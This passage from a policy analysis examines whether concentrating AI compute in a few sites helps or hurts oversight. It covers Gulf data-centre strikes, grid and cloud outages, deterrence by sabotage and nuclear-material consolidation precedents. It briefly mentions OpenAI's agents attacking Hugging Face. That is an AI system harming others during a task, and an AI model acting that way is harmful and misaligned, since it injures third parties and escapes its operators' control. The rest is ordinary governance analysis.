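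In the UAE, almost the same people run the government and the company it would oversee. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42, which owns Stargate UAE, and is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If G42 broke a safety rule, an Emirati regulator would have to enforce it against one of the most powerful men in the state. Neither country has an opposition party, a free press or an independent local government that could do what the people who counted turbines did in Memphis.

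The United States is one host country, but it contains many authorities. They protect oversight best against sudden or crude abuses, which courts can recognise and journalists can describe. They are worse at correcting inaction, because no court can order Congress to regulate AI. They also all operate under the same national constitution, so one new federal law could remove much of the states' independence at once.

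### Whether spreading compute would have helped

If American companies had placed half of their frontier compute in allied countries before these events, most of the outcomes would probably have been the same, because the government relied on its authority over companies or on its own spending.

| Event | What the government or company relied on | Would hosting abroad have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
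| The White House chose a voluntary accord | Its relationship with American companies | No, but host countries could have added binding rules for sites on their soil |
| The federal government tried to override state AI laws | Federal authority over the states | Slightly, as Congress can't repeal another country's laws |
| Trump banned Anthropic from federal work | The government's power as a customer | No |
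| Hegseth told military contractors to drop Anthropic | The contractors' need for military business | No, unless the owner of the site had no such business |
| xAI ran turbines without permits | Gaps in local and state rules | Yes, but another country's rules could have been looser or stricter |

Foreign hosts would have gained the most from the first two. If Washington leaves a gap in the rules, a country can require inspections at its own data centres, even if Congress stops American states from doing the same. The EU already gets some of this power from its market, without hosting much compute.

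Hegseth's order to contractors raises a different problem. If it had taken full effect, Anthropic could have lost most of its chips without any official entering a data centre. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, and four of the five largest owners of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) have shared a large military cloud contract since 2022. Each of the four would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Because the order applied to military contractors, a Microsoft site in Portugal would have given Anthropic no protection, while a cloud company without military contracts could have kept its chips running even in Texas.

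## Attacks, outages and other physical failures of concentrated sites

A company can also lose the use of its chips because someone bombs the building, the electricity fails or a software fault spreads. A large failure of this kind is not in itself evidence against concentration, though critics often cite such failures. The loss might have been just as large with the compute spread out, and it may have deprived customers of a service without making anyone less able to monitor AI development, respond to an incident or enforce a rule.

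### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting did further damage.

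AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres that can take over from one another. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that zones in the same region lie within 100 km of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. This separation protects against a fire or a local power cut, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says defeated the standard recovery plans. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed, as did banking apps, the ride-hailing service Careem and the food-delivery service Talabat. The business news site EnterpriseAM also went down, and recovered by moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand from its own systems.

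On 30 April Amazon said that repairs in the UAE would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). By then another Iranian strike, reported on 1 April, had hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecoms company that manages AWS systems in Bahrain, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened American companies the day before, and AWS had reported another disruption in Bahrain the previous week (NewsX's *Iran strikes Amazon cloud units in Bahrain following IRGC threats* (2026)). In July Iran said it had hit two Amazon data centres in Bahrain with missiles.

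On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). Customers who had kept data only in the Bahrain region, or only in the worst-hit UAE zone, cannot get it back. According to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), most customers had already recovered elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Amazon is replacing the equipment but has not said when it will finish.

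The drones hit data centres that an American company had built abroad, so American dominance of compute didn't cause this loss. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as the war approached, says that slow permitting and grid bottlenecks at home were pushing American companies towards the Gulf, where energy was cheap. It warns that Iran and its allies might attack data centres there as they had attacked oil facilities. If Amazon had served its Gulf customers from Virginia, their connections would have been slower but would still have worked in March.

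Clustering within the region made the loss larger, because zones less than 100 km apart were within range of the same attack. But the disruption stayed local, and AWS has 39 regions.

There is little sign that the strikes damaged oversight. Nobody has reported that frontier models were being trained at these sites or that a regulator depended on them. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

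The strikes showed how little outsiders learn when a site fails. For the first 24 hours, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". After the July strikes, European satellite images confirmed damage at both Bahraini sites but couldn't show how bad it was, and Amazon declined to comment (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). An authority with only this information would know that a site had been hit, but not which machines still worked. Any inspectors who had stored their logs only in Bahrain would have lost them for good.

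### Sixty data centres leaving the grid at once

On 10 July 2024, about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing power from the grid almost simultaneously, removing 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, later reviewed the event. A surge arrester had failed on a high-voltage line, and as automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line, the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Data centres normally run on batteries during a dip. But many of these had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched them to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand.

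The data centres were largely fine, but everyone else on the grid was at risk because power stations were suddenly producing 1,500 MW that nobody was using. Voltage rose, and the grid's operators had to bring it down.

Concentration made this event larger. One faulty line could affect 60 data centres because they were close together, and similar controls made them all react the same way. A single campus could now cause a drop of similar size. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, excluding cooling.

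The event didn't reduce anyone's ability to oversee AI, but it matters for the plans, described earlier, for governments to stop a data centre by cutting its electricity. These 60 data centres left the grid and kept running. The largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they need at full load, but to be sure of stopping one, a government would have to send people in to shut off the batteries and generators too. It would also have to warn the grid operator, because disconnecting a gigawatt campus without notice would do to the grid what the voltage dips did in Virginia. An emergency plan should therefore probably specify a shutdown in stages.

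### A software fault in Amazon's Virginia region

A software fault caused the October 2025 failure of Amazon's Virginia cloud region, without any physical damage. Amazon traced the failure to the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of a program, each in a different availability zone, kept this list up to date. One copy fell behind and overwrote a newer version of the list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left no addresses. Computers across the region, including Amazon's own, could no longer find the database, though it was otherwise working.

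Engineers restored the list in a little over two and a half hours. But by then the system that assigns work to physical servers had lost track of many of them, and the backlog overloaded it. Customers could not start new servers normally for about fourteen hours. Many services had problems, including Snapchat, several British banks and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

The Virginia fault caused no physical damage but disrupted services on several continents. The loss was larger because so many companies depended on one provider, and because AWS ran some of its worldwide functions from this one region. Doubling the number of buildings in Virginia would not have helped, because they would all have used the same list. By contrast, most of the world didn't notice when drones wrecked buildings in two countries in March 2026.

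Of the three failures, the AWS outage came closest to harming oversight. AWS warned that changes to user permissions might fail, even for customers in other regions, and for a time many customers couldn't reach its support desk. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to cut off customers who break the rules, which a company would do partly by changing permissions. An order to cut someone off that morning might have been delayed. Whistleblowers also use Signal to reach journalists.

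### Modelling the strain on regional grids

Chen and colleagues calculate a stress index by dividing data centres' electricity use in a region by the region's generation. For 2030, they project an index of nearly 0.5 for Ireland and between 0.20 and 0.30 for Virginia, Nebraska and Washington State. They expect data centres in each of the five biggest hubs, which include Ireland and Virginia, to use more than 15 terawatt-hours a year. That is a constant draw of about 1,700 MW, slightly more than the demand lost in July 2024. Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America and could absorb the loss. In Ireland, 1,700 MW would be close to half of the country's average output, so a simultaneous disconnection would be far more dangerous.

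The method is weaker than its precise figures make it seem. The researchers estimated where companies will build by having GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, read company reports and news articles. Their formula bases a place's chance of getting a new data centre on how relevant the texts about it are, multiplied by how positive they sound, from −1 to +1. Taken literally, it can give a place with bad press a negative probability. The paper also calls the 0.25 threshold "high" stress in one section and "moderate" in another. A ratio of yearly totals can't show whether sixty data centres would disconnect within the same minute, because that depends on their controls.

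The ranking is still a useful rough guide to where one grid failure would affect many data centres at once. A strained grid doesn't stop inspectors from entering a building, but it does affect oversight, mainly by pushing new construction elsewhere, sometimes to countries where the physical risks are greater.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could make the world safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival succeeds, it might dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone might die. Other states have a strong reason to disable the project first. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the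 data centre. A government that expects this will hold back from such a project. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage appeals to overseers because it doesn't require the host government's agreement. The kill switches and shared votes discussed earlier work only if the United States accepts them. China could threaten sabotage today if it knows where the project is and can reach it, which is much easier when the compute is on a few huge campuses. But the threat doesn't help countries that can't carry it out.

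How reliable would the threat have to be? Suppose that a government gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if rivals disable it, and that rivals succeed with probability q. Holding back is the better choice only if

q × L > (1 − q) × G, or equivalently q > G ÷ (G + L).

To deter a government, rivals need better than even odds of success if the prize is as large as the loss, and 91% if it is ten times as large. The threat is therefore least effective against its intended target, a government that thinks superintelligence will decide who runs the world.

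Sabotage might also achieve little. The five largest campuses hold about 13% of the world's AI compute. If an attacker destroyed all five and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips would make up the loss in about eight weeks. The companies that used those campuses would take longer to recover because they would have to outbid everyone else for replacements. A single attack could delay one project by months, but a rival would have to keep attacking to hold back a whole country. Iran did keep attacking in Bahrain, and the cloud region there is still offline.

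States would also struggle to know when to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside. Epoch AI recently cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu campus by almost half, though nothing at the site had changed. States may also act on far weaker evidence than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would like. Iranian state television said that the March attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any military was using them.

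The same analysis explains when a data centre is a lawful target in war. It must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker who is in doubt must treat it as civilian. A data centre does not become a lawful target just because it once trained a model that an army now uses. A rival that bombed a data centre because of what a training run might produce would struggle to meet that standard, and outside a war it would first need a legal justification for using force at all.

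The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. States have sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes before, including Iran's, but an attack on a campus in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power. Both sides would have to agree on how much sabotage falls short of war, without having tested that limit. The Gulf strikes provide little evidence about this because the war had already begun.

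The threat also gives governments a reason to hide, bury or scatter their compute. Doing so would weaken satellite monitoring and on-site inspection, which do more for day-to-day oversight than the threat of an attack. Supporters can reply that an underground gigawatt campus would take years to build, and that rivals would see the digging and could act before it was finished. This is plausible for one large site, but less so for a hundred small ones running a training method that tolerates the loss of several.

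Stargate UAE is the nearest thing to a real test. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened it by name (Atalan, in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*), and Gulf officials said they would press on. But by mid-September, more than a year after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share, and the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The threat may not have caused the delay in signing. If it did, it held up the project and also encouraged the UAE to build its next data centres underground, where they would be harder to observe.

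### What hardening and backup sites protect

AWS protects its data centres with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which don't keep out drones. Brookings lists stronger measures, such as reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defences, but warns that they are expensive and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A cluster stops without its transformers or cooling, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the chips. Even a successful defence can do damage, as when air defences intercepted an Iranian weapon over Dubai and falling debris hit an Oracle building.

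Joe Dominguez, head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion data centre in the Middle East if a $5,000 drone could destroy it (Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*). He is right that an attack can cost far less than the site it targets, but one small drone would probably not destroy a whole campus, and his company profits when data centres are built in the United States. Experts told Axios that American sites could be vulnerable too, and that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in wartime.

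Backup sites protect against more kinds of failure, but they require extra capacity, and the amount depends on how many sites share the work. If a company has n equal sites and wants to keep full service after losing f of them, it must buy n ÷ (n − f) times the capacity it would otherwise need.

| Number of sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | Extra capacity to survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
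| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

The UAE has three zones, so surviving the loss of two means buying everything three times. Spreading the work over ten sites makes protection much cheaper, but only if one event can't hit several of them. Atalan proposes that the Gulf states host backup capacity for each other. That would help after a fire or an isolated attack, but Iran struck the UAE and Bahrain in the same wave. His other suggestion, backup capacity in places such as India, Singapore and the United States, is safer. Within a couple of weeks of the strikes, some customers had asked Indian companies about up to 500 MW of capacity.

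Spare chips mainly help keep models available to users. A hospital or an army that relies on a model may need them, but a developer whose training run stops can resume from its last saved copy when it finds other hardware. Saved copies are cheap to store, since a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on an ordinary hard drive. However, each extra copy gives thieves another target.

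Oversight needs even less hardware. Inspectors need the chip register, usage logs and sensor readings to survive, and a way to give the operator orders that doesn't rely on the failed cloud region. Copying those records to a second country costs almost nothing compared with a data centre. The copies would be confidential, but stealing them would not give anyone a working model.

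## Nuclear materials: what moving them to fewer sites did for security

Governments have been moving nuclear material to fewer sites for more than thirty years. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% U-235, or plutonium, which reactors produce and chemical plants separate from the used fuel. At the end of the Cold War, hundreds of buildings around the world held one or the other. The effort to empty them is the closest precedent for moving AI chips into a few monitored sites.

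### How bomb material ended up in hundreds of buildings

From the 1950s to the 1970s, hundreds of research reactors that used highly enriched uranium (HEU) opened in dozens of countries. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied most of the HEU. Scientists used the reactors to test materials, train staff and make medical isotopes. Some reactors were on university campuses, and some had no armed guards.

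The Soviet weapons programme left a much larger stock. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) that 332 buildings in Russia and the other newly independent states needed modern security systems. American teams had finished work in 113 of them by February 2000, but those buildings held only about 7% of the 650 tonnes of material that the US Department of Energy (DOE) had identified.

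A bomb takes as little as 25 kg of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kg of plutonium, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010). The simplest design, and the easiest for terrorists to build, takes at least 50 kg of HEU, but even that much uranium metal would fit in a three-litre container. Theft from any one building could therefore be enough for a bomb. *Consolidation* (Bunn and Harrell, 2012) argues that this makes the number of sites more important than the amount of material. A store with 100 tonnes of plutonium isn't a dramatically bigger theft risk than a store with one tonne, because thieves will go wherever stealing is easiest. This is the same weakest-link risk as in the earlier example comparing one site with ten.

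Removing nuclear material from a site ends the risk there, whereas better guards can only reduce it. Guards also cost money every year at every site. The main drawback of moving the material is that armed attackers have their best chance during the journey.

### What four programmes achieved

| Programme | Material removed or converted | Places emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Project Sapphire, Kazakhstan, 1994 | 581 kg of HEU | 1 factory |
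| Consolidation and conversion in Russia, 1999 to 2010 | Over 12,000 kg of HEU | 1 site and 25 buildings |
| Removals from research reactors and other civilian sites, to early 2012 | 3,125 kg of HEU | Over 50 sites |
| US nuclear weapons complex, to 2012 | Hundreds of kilograms from one Los Alamos site alone | Two national laboratories and dozens of buildings |

Project Sapphire was the simplest case because it involved one site and an owner who wanted the material gone. In autumn 1993 American officials learned of HEU in an ill-protected factory in Kazakhstan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). It was left over from a Soviet submarine project, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the amount at 581 kg, enough for about 23 bombs at GAO's figure of 25 kg each. Kazakhstan's president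 initiated the removal, and Russia knew about it. Three American transport planes took the uranium to the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where technicians later diluted it for civilian use (The Astana Times, *Project Sapphire*).

A site that has been cleared of nuclear material may later be used to store it again. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same factory as part of a peace deal.

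In Russia, the United States paid for conversion, which means mixing highly enriched uranium (HEU) with less enriched uranium until it can't be used directly in a bomb. It also hoped to empty 5 sites and 50 buildings by 2010. The programme converted a great deal of uranium but emptied only one site and half the planned number of buildings. In 2012 Russia still had more than 200 buildings with HEU or separated plutonium.

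The Russian programme dealt with almost four times as much HEU as the removals from civilian sites in other countries, but it emptied one site, while the removals emptied fifty or more. If a thief would need material from only one site, the removals probably did more to prevent theft, though many of the reactors had held only small amounts.

Most of the research reactors could give up HEU because they could run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb. Between 1978 and 2011, 62 reactors switched fuel and about 125 shut down, together about two-thirds of those that had used HEU. The United States and Russia then took back much of the fuel they had supplied. By the end of 2011, 20 countries had got rid of all their weapons-usable material and 32 still had some, which implies that more than 50 had once held it. In *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), the non-profit Nuclear Threat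 Initiative (NTI) counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram, and it still gives that number on its website.

ExchangeMonitor (2015), a trade publication, reports that from April 2009 to December 2013 the DOE removed 1,581 kg of HEU and plutonium and diluted another 4,900 kg of HEU, both well above its targets. It also reports that the two efforts cost over $600 million, or more than $90,000 per kilogram. Over the same period, the department missed its targets for converting reactors and for improving security at Russian buildings.

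The number of countries fell by more than half, but the removals in the table total 3,125 kg, only about 0.25% of the world's HEU. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the independent expert group IPFM, estimates the world stock at 1,240 tonnes. Countries without nuclear weapons now hold only about 4 tonnes. More than 90% of the HEU removed went to the United States or Russia, which already had most of the world's stock.

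### Clearing Livermore

Within the United States, consolidation was mainly a way to save money. Stricter security requirements after the attacks of September 2001 made every site with bomb material more expensive to guard. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that runs the weapons complex, complained of "too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites" (NNSA 2008). It had already moved material out of a vulnerable area at Los Alamos, and over half of that went to a high-security building in Nevada, according to the NNSA's announcement. IPFM's *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008) describes the removal of bomb material from Sandia National Laboratories as the first stage of a plan to keep such material at only five NNSA sites by 2012.

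Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took longer. The first plutonium left in late 2006. The NNSA set a 2014 deadline for finishing the removal, then moved it up to 2012 (*Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, 2013). On 21 September 2012, the NNSA announced that all material requiring the two highest levels of protection had been removed. Plaue (2012), a federal safety official at the laboratory, wrote in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012* that the main motive was to cut security costs. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) puts the potential saving at about $40 million a year and lists five sites that received the material, including Y-12.

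### Why owners resisted

Bunn and Harrell found that technical problems were often easier to solve than political and organisational ones. Low-enriched fuel slightly weakens the neutron beams that some reactors produce for experiments, but engineers can often compensate. Some reactors never need refuelling, so their operators would have to buy a new load of fuel just to convert.

Staff also feared for their jobs. In Russia, according to some reports, people earned more if they worked with dangerous materials. Staff at one Russian site thought closing its main research reactor would be "the end" of the site, although only a few of its roughly 10,000 employees worked at the reactor.

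Some governments used their HEU to bargain. Belarus withdrew its promise to give up its stock after the United States imposed sanctions over charges of election-rigging. Libya delayed a shipment because its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, felt slighted. South Africa asked why it should surrender a small stock while the United States and Russia kept hundreds of tonnes.

Russia said that all its material was secure and that it therefore did not need to consolidate it. American officials hoped to sign a formal agreement on the programme in July 2009, but the agreement did not pass an internal Russian government review. The officials also knew of no plan by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to shrink its complex, so there was little they could offer to help with.

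American laboratories may have had similar motives. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) followed allegations that Livermore had set up unique testing capabilities so it could keep material past the deadline. The allegations alone don't prove that motive, but any laboratory with equipment that no other site has can argue that it needs to keep its material.

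Bunn and Harrell propose requiring expensive security wherever HEU or plutonium is present, so that owners save money by giving the material up. The American experience supports this proposal, since the DOE cleared dozens of its own buildings partly because it had to pay to protect them. Russia had weaker financial reasons to do the same.

### The break-in at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, eight weeks before the NNSA announced that Livermore was clear, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into Y-12. The site had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The activists cut through three fences and reached the building that stores most of the American stockpile of HEU, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO. They defaced the building and hit its wall with a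 hammer, but did not get inside.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that several layers of security had failed on the same night.

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fence alarms | They worked, but nobody sent a guard promptly |
| Fixed camera | It had been broken for about six months |
| Movable camera | It showed the intruders, but the officer using it didn't notice them |
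| Guards in the building | One silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others took the hammering for maintenance work |
| First guard to arrive | The guard noticed the intruders only when they walked up to the car to surrender |

These failures had common causes. Managers had let a backlog of repairs build up and had classified the cameras as less than critical, so fixing them could wait. Separate contractors managed the equipment and the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor made up for broken equipment in other ways, such as by sending an officer to look. Their favourable reports on the site relied on the contractors' self-assessments. The inspectors concluded that confidence in Y-12's security had been "unjustified".

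Several layers of protection add less security if bad management can weaken them all at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a site has four layers and each misses an intruder 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four will miss only one intruder in 10,000. Now suppose that the site is badly run 5% of the time, and that each layer then misses 70% of intruders. All four will miss about one intruder in 80. Adding a fifth layer under the same managers would help much less than it would if the layers failed independently.

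The break-in undermines the assumption that an owner with fewer sites will spend more on securing each one. In December 2011, the NNSA had told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because of changes in the area it had to protect. The guards' contractor ended nightly patrols inside buildings and planned to cut 70 jobs, but dropped the job cuts after the break-in. This doesn't show that the uranium would have been safer in ten places, because the same agency would have run them all, perhaps with the same weaknesses, and thieves could have chosen the least secure one.

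The inspectors also compared Y-12 with other sites, which they could not have done if the country had kept all its material at one site. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classified its cameras as critical, and NNSA officials said that similar sites usually repaired critical equipment within a day. At Y-12, a senior contractor official said the goal was five to ten days.

Testing the guards was also difficult. About a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol car, and the testers had to rewrite it. The DOE Office of Inspector General opened another inquiry.

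### How chips differ from uranium

**Useful life.** U-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, and highly enriched uranium may remain dangerous even after use as reactor fuel. If a reactor splits half the U-235 in fuel enriched to 90%, the remaining uranium is still about 82% U-235, compared with about 80% in the Hiroshima bomb. A country that removes all its highly enriched uranium and makes no more has solved the problem permanently.

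Chips age quickly, and new ones keep arriving. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use today will make up 16% of the total in two years and 6% in three. A programme that only collected existing chips would soon miss most of that capacity, so its main task would have to be making sure that new chips went to approved sites. The small number of chipmakers should make this easier. Old chips would still need watching, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

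Most highly enriched uranium is in weapons or in storage, so moving it interrupts little. Research reactors are a better comparison for chips because people were using them. Converting or closing two-thirds of those reactors took 33 years, even though a replacement fuel existed for many of them. No harmless kind of chip could replace the ones AI developers use.

Compensating chip owners would also cost far more than compensating owners of HEU. Bunn and Harrell suggest offering about $25,000 per kilogram for weapon-grade HEU. At that price, the 4 tonnes in countries without nuclear weapons would cost $100 million. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so buying the world's roughly 40 million H100 equivalents would cost more than $1 trillion. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid most of this expense by letting owners keep their chips, but owners would still lose income while the chips were in transit.

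Clearing Livermore took nearly six years from the first shipment, while the draft treaty allows 120 days. Moving chips should be much faster because they don't need radiation shielding or the same kind of armed convoys, but a treaty would cover whole countries rather than one laboratory.

Kazakhstan could not use its uranium once it was in Tennessee, but a company can move its chips to another state and keep using them over the internet. Consolidating chips should therefore meet less resistance from researchers than consolidation did at reactors. But guards and fences do much less to prevent misuse of chips, because a customer can rent them and train a dangerous model without going near the building. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody had stolen the chips they ran on. Guards at Y-12 have succeeded if the uranium stays where it is, but inspectors at a data centre also need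 to know what the chips are being used for.

Stealing nuclear material leaves the store short by the amount taken, but Bunn and Harrell report that in almost all known thefts of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, nobody knew material was missing until the authorities seized it. Theft of model weights is even harder to detect because the thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. The police can also never be sure they have recovered every copy.

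Stealing enough chips to matter is much harder. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11,700 H100s running for 100 days, which is too many chips to take in one theft. The argument that one theft is enough therefore applies strongly to weights but only weakly to chips.

### Which lessons survive

The most useful lesson for AI companies is that expensive security requirements led American nuclear laboratories to keep material at fewer sites. If a regulator required expensive protection wherever a company kept a frontier model's weights, the company would have a similar incentive, and the regulator would not need to choose the sites or pay for the move. AI companies also have a stronger reason to watch costs than government laboratories do. The rule would have to cover copies that run for customers as well as copies in storage, or most of the risk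 would remain.

The nuclear programmes also show that measuring progress by quantity can mislead. Converting twelve tonnes of HEU still left Russia with more than 200 buildings to protect. An AI security agency could make the same mistake by reporting only the share of chips at approved sites. It should also count the places that hold a copy of the weights and, for a treaty like MIRI's, estimate how many clusters remain outside monitoring.

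Having few sites doesn't ensure that anyone inspects them. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2015, based on a GAO review, that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites in at least two decades. Those sites held almost 3,600 kg of US-supplied HEU. An inspectorate for AI data centres would need a fixed schedule of visits and its own budget. It should also run its own tests of the guards and equipment, without telling the operator what the tests will be, since Y-12's weaknesses went unnoticed while the government relied on contractors' reports. Having at least two sites under different management would let the inspectorate compare their performance, though each extra copy of the model weights would increase the risk of theft.

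When relations between governments broke down, the security gains from removing material lasted better than those from improving sites. The United States spent more than $1 billion on security at Russian nuclear sites, but Russia ended nearly all cooperation in December 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that little was known about conditions at the sites after that. Experts told GAO that the sites probably still protected their material from outsiders, but probably not well enough from their own staff. Securing the uranium already removed from Kazakhstan did not depend on further Russian cooperation.

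The same risk applies to monitored data centres. If the host government expels the inspectors, it keeps the chips, and the inspectors can no longer see most of what they could before. Removing chips would be less permanent than removing uranium, because a country that gave up its chips could buy more. Removal would help most if suppliers also refused to replace them.

Security has also declined in countries that kept their nuclear material. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that their median score fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 index, the first fall since the index began in 2012. Eight of them had increased their stocks. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. That same year, Russia formally left an agreement that required both countries to dispose of weapons plutonium.

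Consolidation was hardest in the countries with the most material. The programmes emptied sites in Chile, Romania and Turkey, while Russia kept its 200 buildings. Consolidating chips could similarly close small clusters in countries with little bargaining power but leave the biggest campuses in the United States and China under the control of their governments and owners.

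## Nuclear sites: political control and dependence on a few facilities

Moving uranium to fewer sites made theft less likely, but it left each remaining site under the control of its host government. In 1946, American planners proposed that an international authority own the most dangerous atomic plants and spread them over several countries, but governments never adopted the plan. Several countries later came to depend on a single nuclear site, and their experience helps show what might happen to AI oversight if a few campuses became indispensable.

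### The plan to spread atomic plants among nations

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs or the plants to make them. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to work out how an international body might control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical thinker. Their proposal became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

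The consultants rejected a scheme in which each country would run its own plants, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions as well as its equipment. The consultants also doubted that a job that was only policing would attract people who understood the technology well enough.

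The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research. This would simplify inspection, because any enrichment plant under national control would break the rules, whatever its purpose. Governments and companies would keep the safer work. Acheson's committee singled out this limit on the Authority's role for praise in its covering letter to the official edition.

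The authority would still have to build its plants on some country's territory, and that country could send in troops. The consultants therefore wanted the authority's charter to distribute plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would give a "clear signal of warlike intent", and the others would still have plants on their own soil to respond with.

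Suppose five countries each host two of the world's ten equally sized plants. A government that seizes both plants on its territory gets 20% of the world's capacity. If one country hosted all ten, its government could seize all of the capacity and leave other countries with none. AI compute today is closer to the second case. If the US government took over every AI data centre on its territory, it would have about 72% of the world's compute, and more than a third of the rest would be in China.

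The plan relied on a delay between seizing a plant and having a bomb. A seized AI campus might hold a finished model ready to run, so spreading the chips would not give other governments the same warning. Spreading plants also meant that if the authority collapsed, countries that had never built an enrichment plant would have one. Some AI proposals carry a similar risk.

### What Baruch changed and why the talks failed

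President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

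The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, then agree on controls, with the veto kept in place. Soviet diplomats also expected countries friendly to the United States to hold a majority in the authority, which would own mines and plants inside the Soviet Union. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

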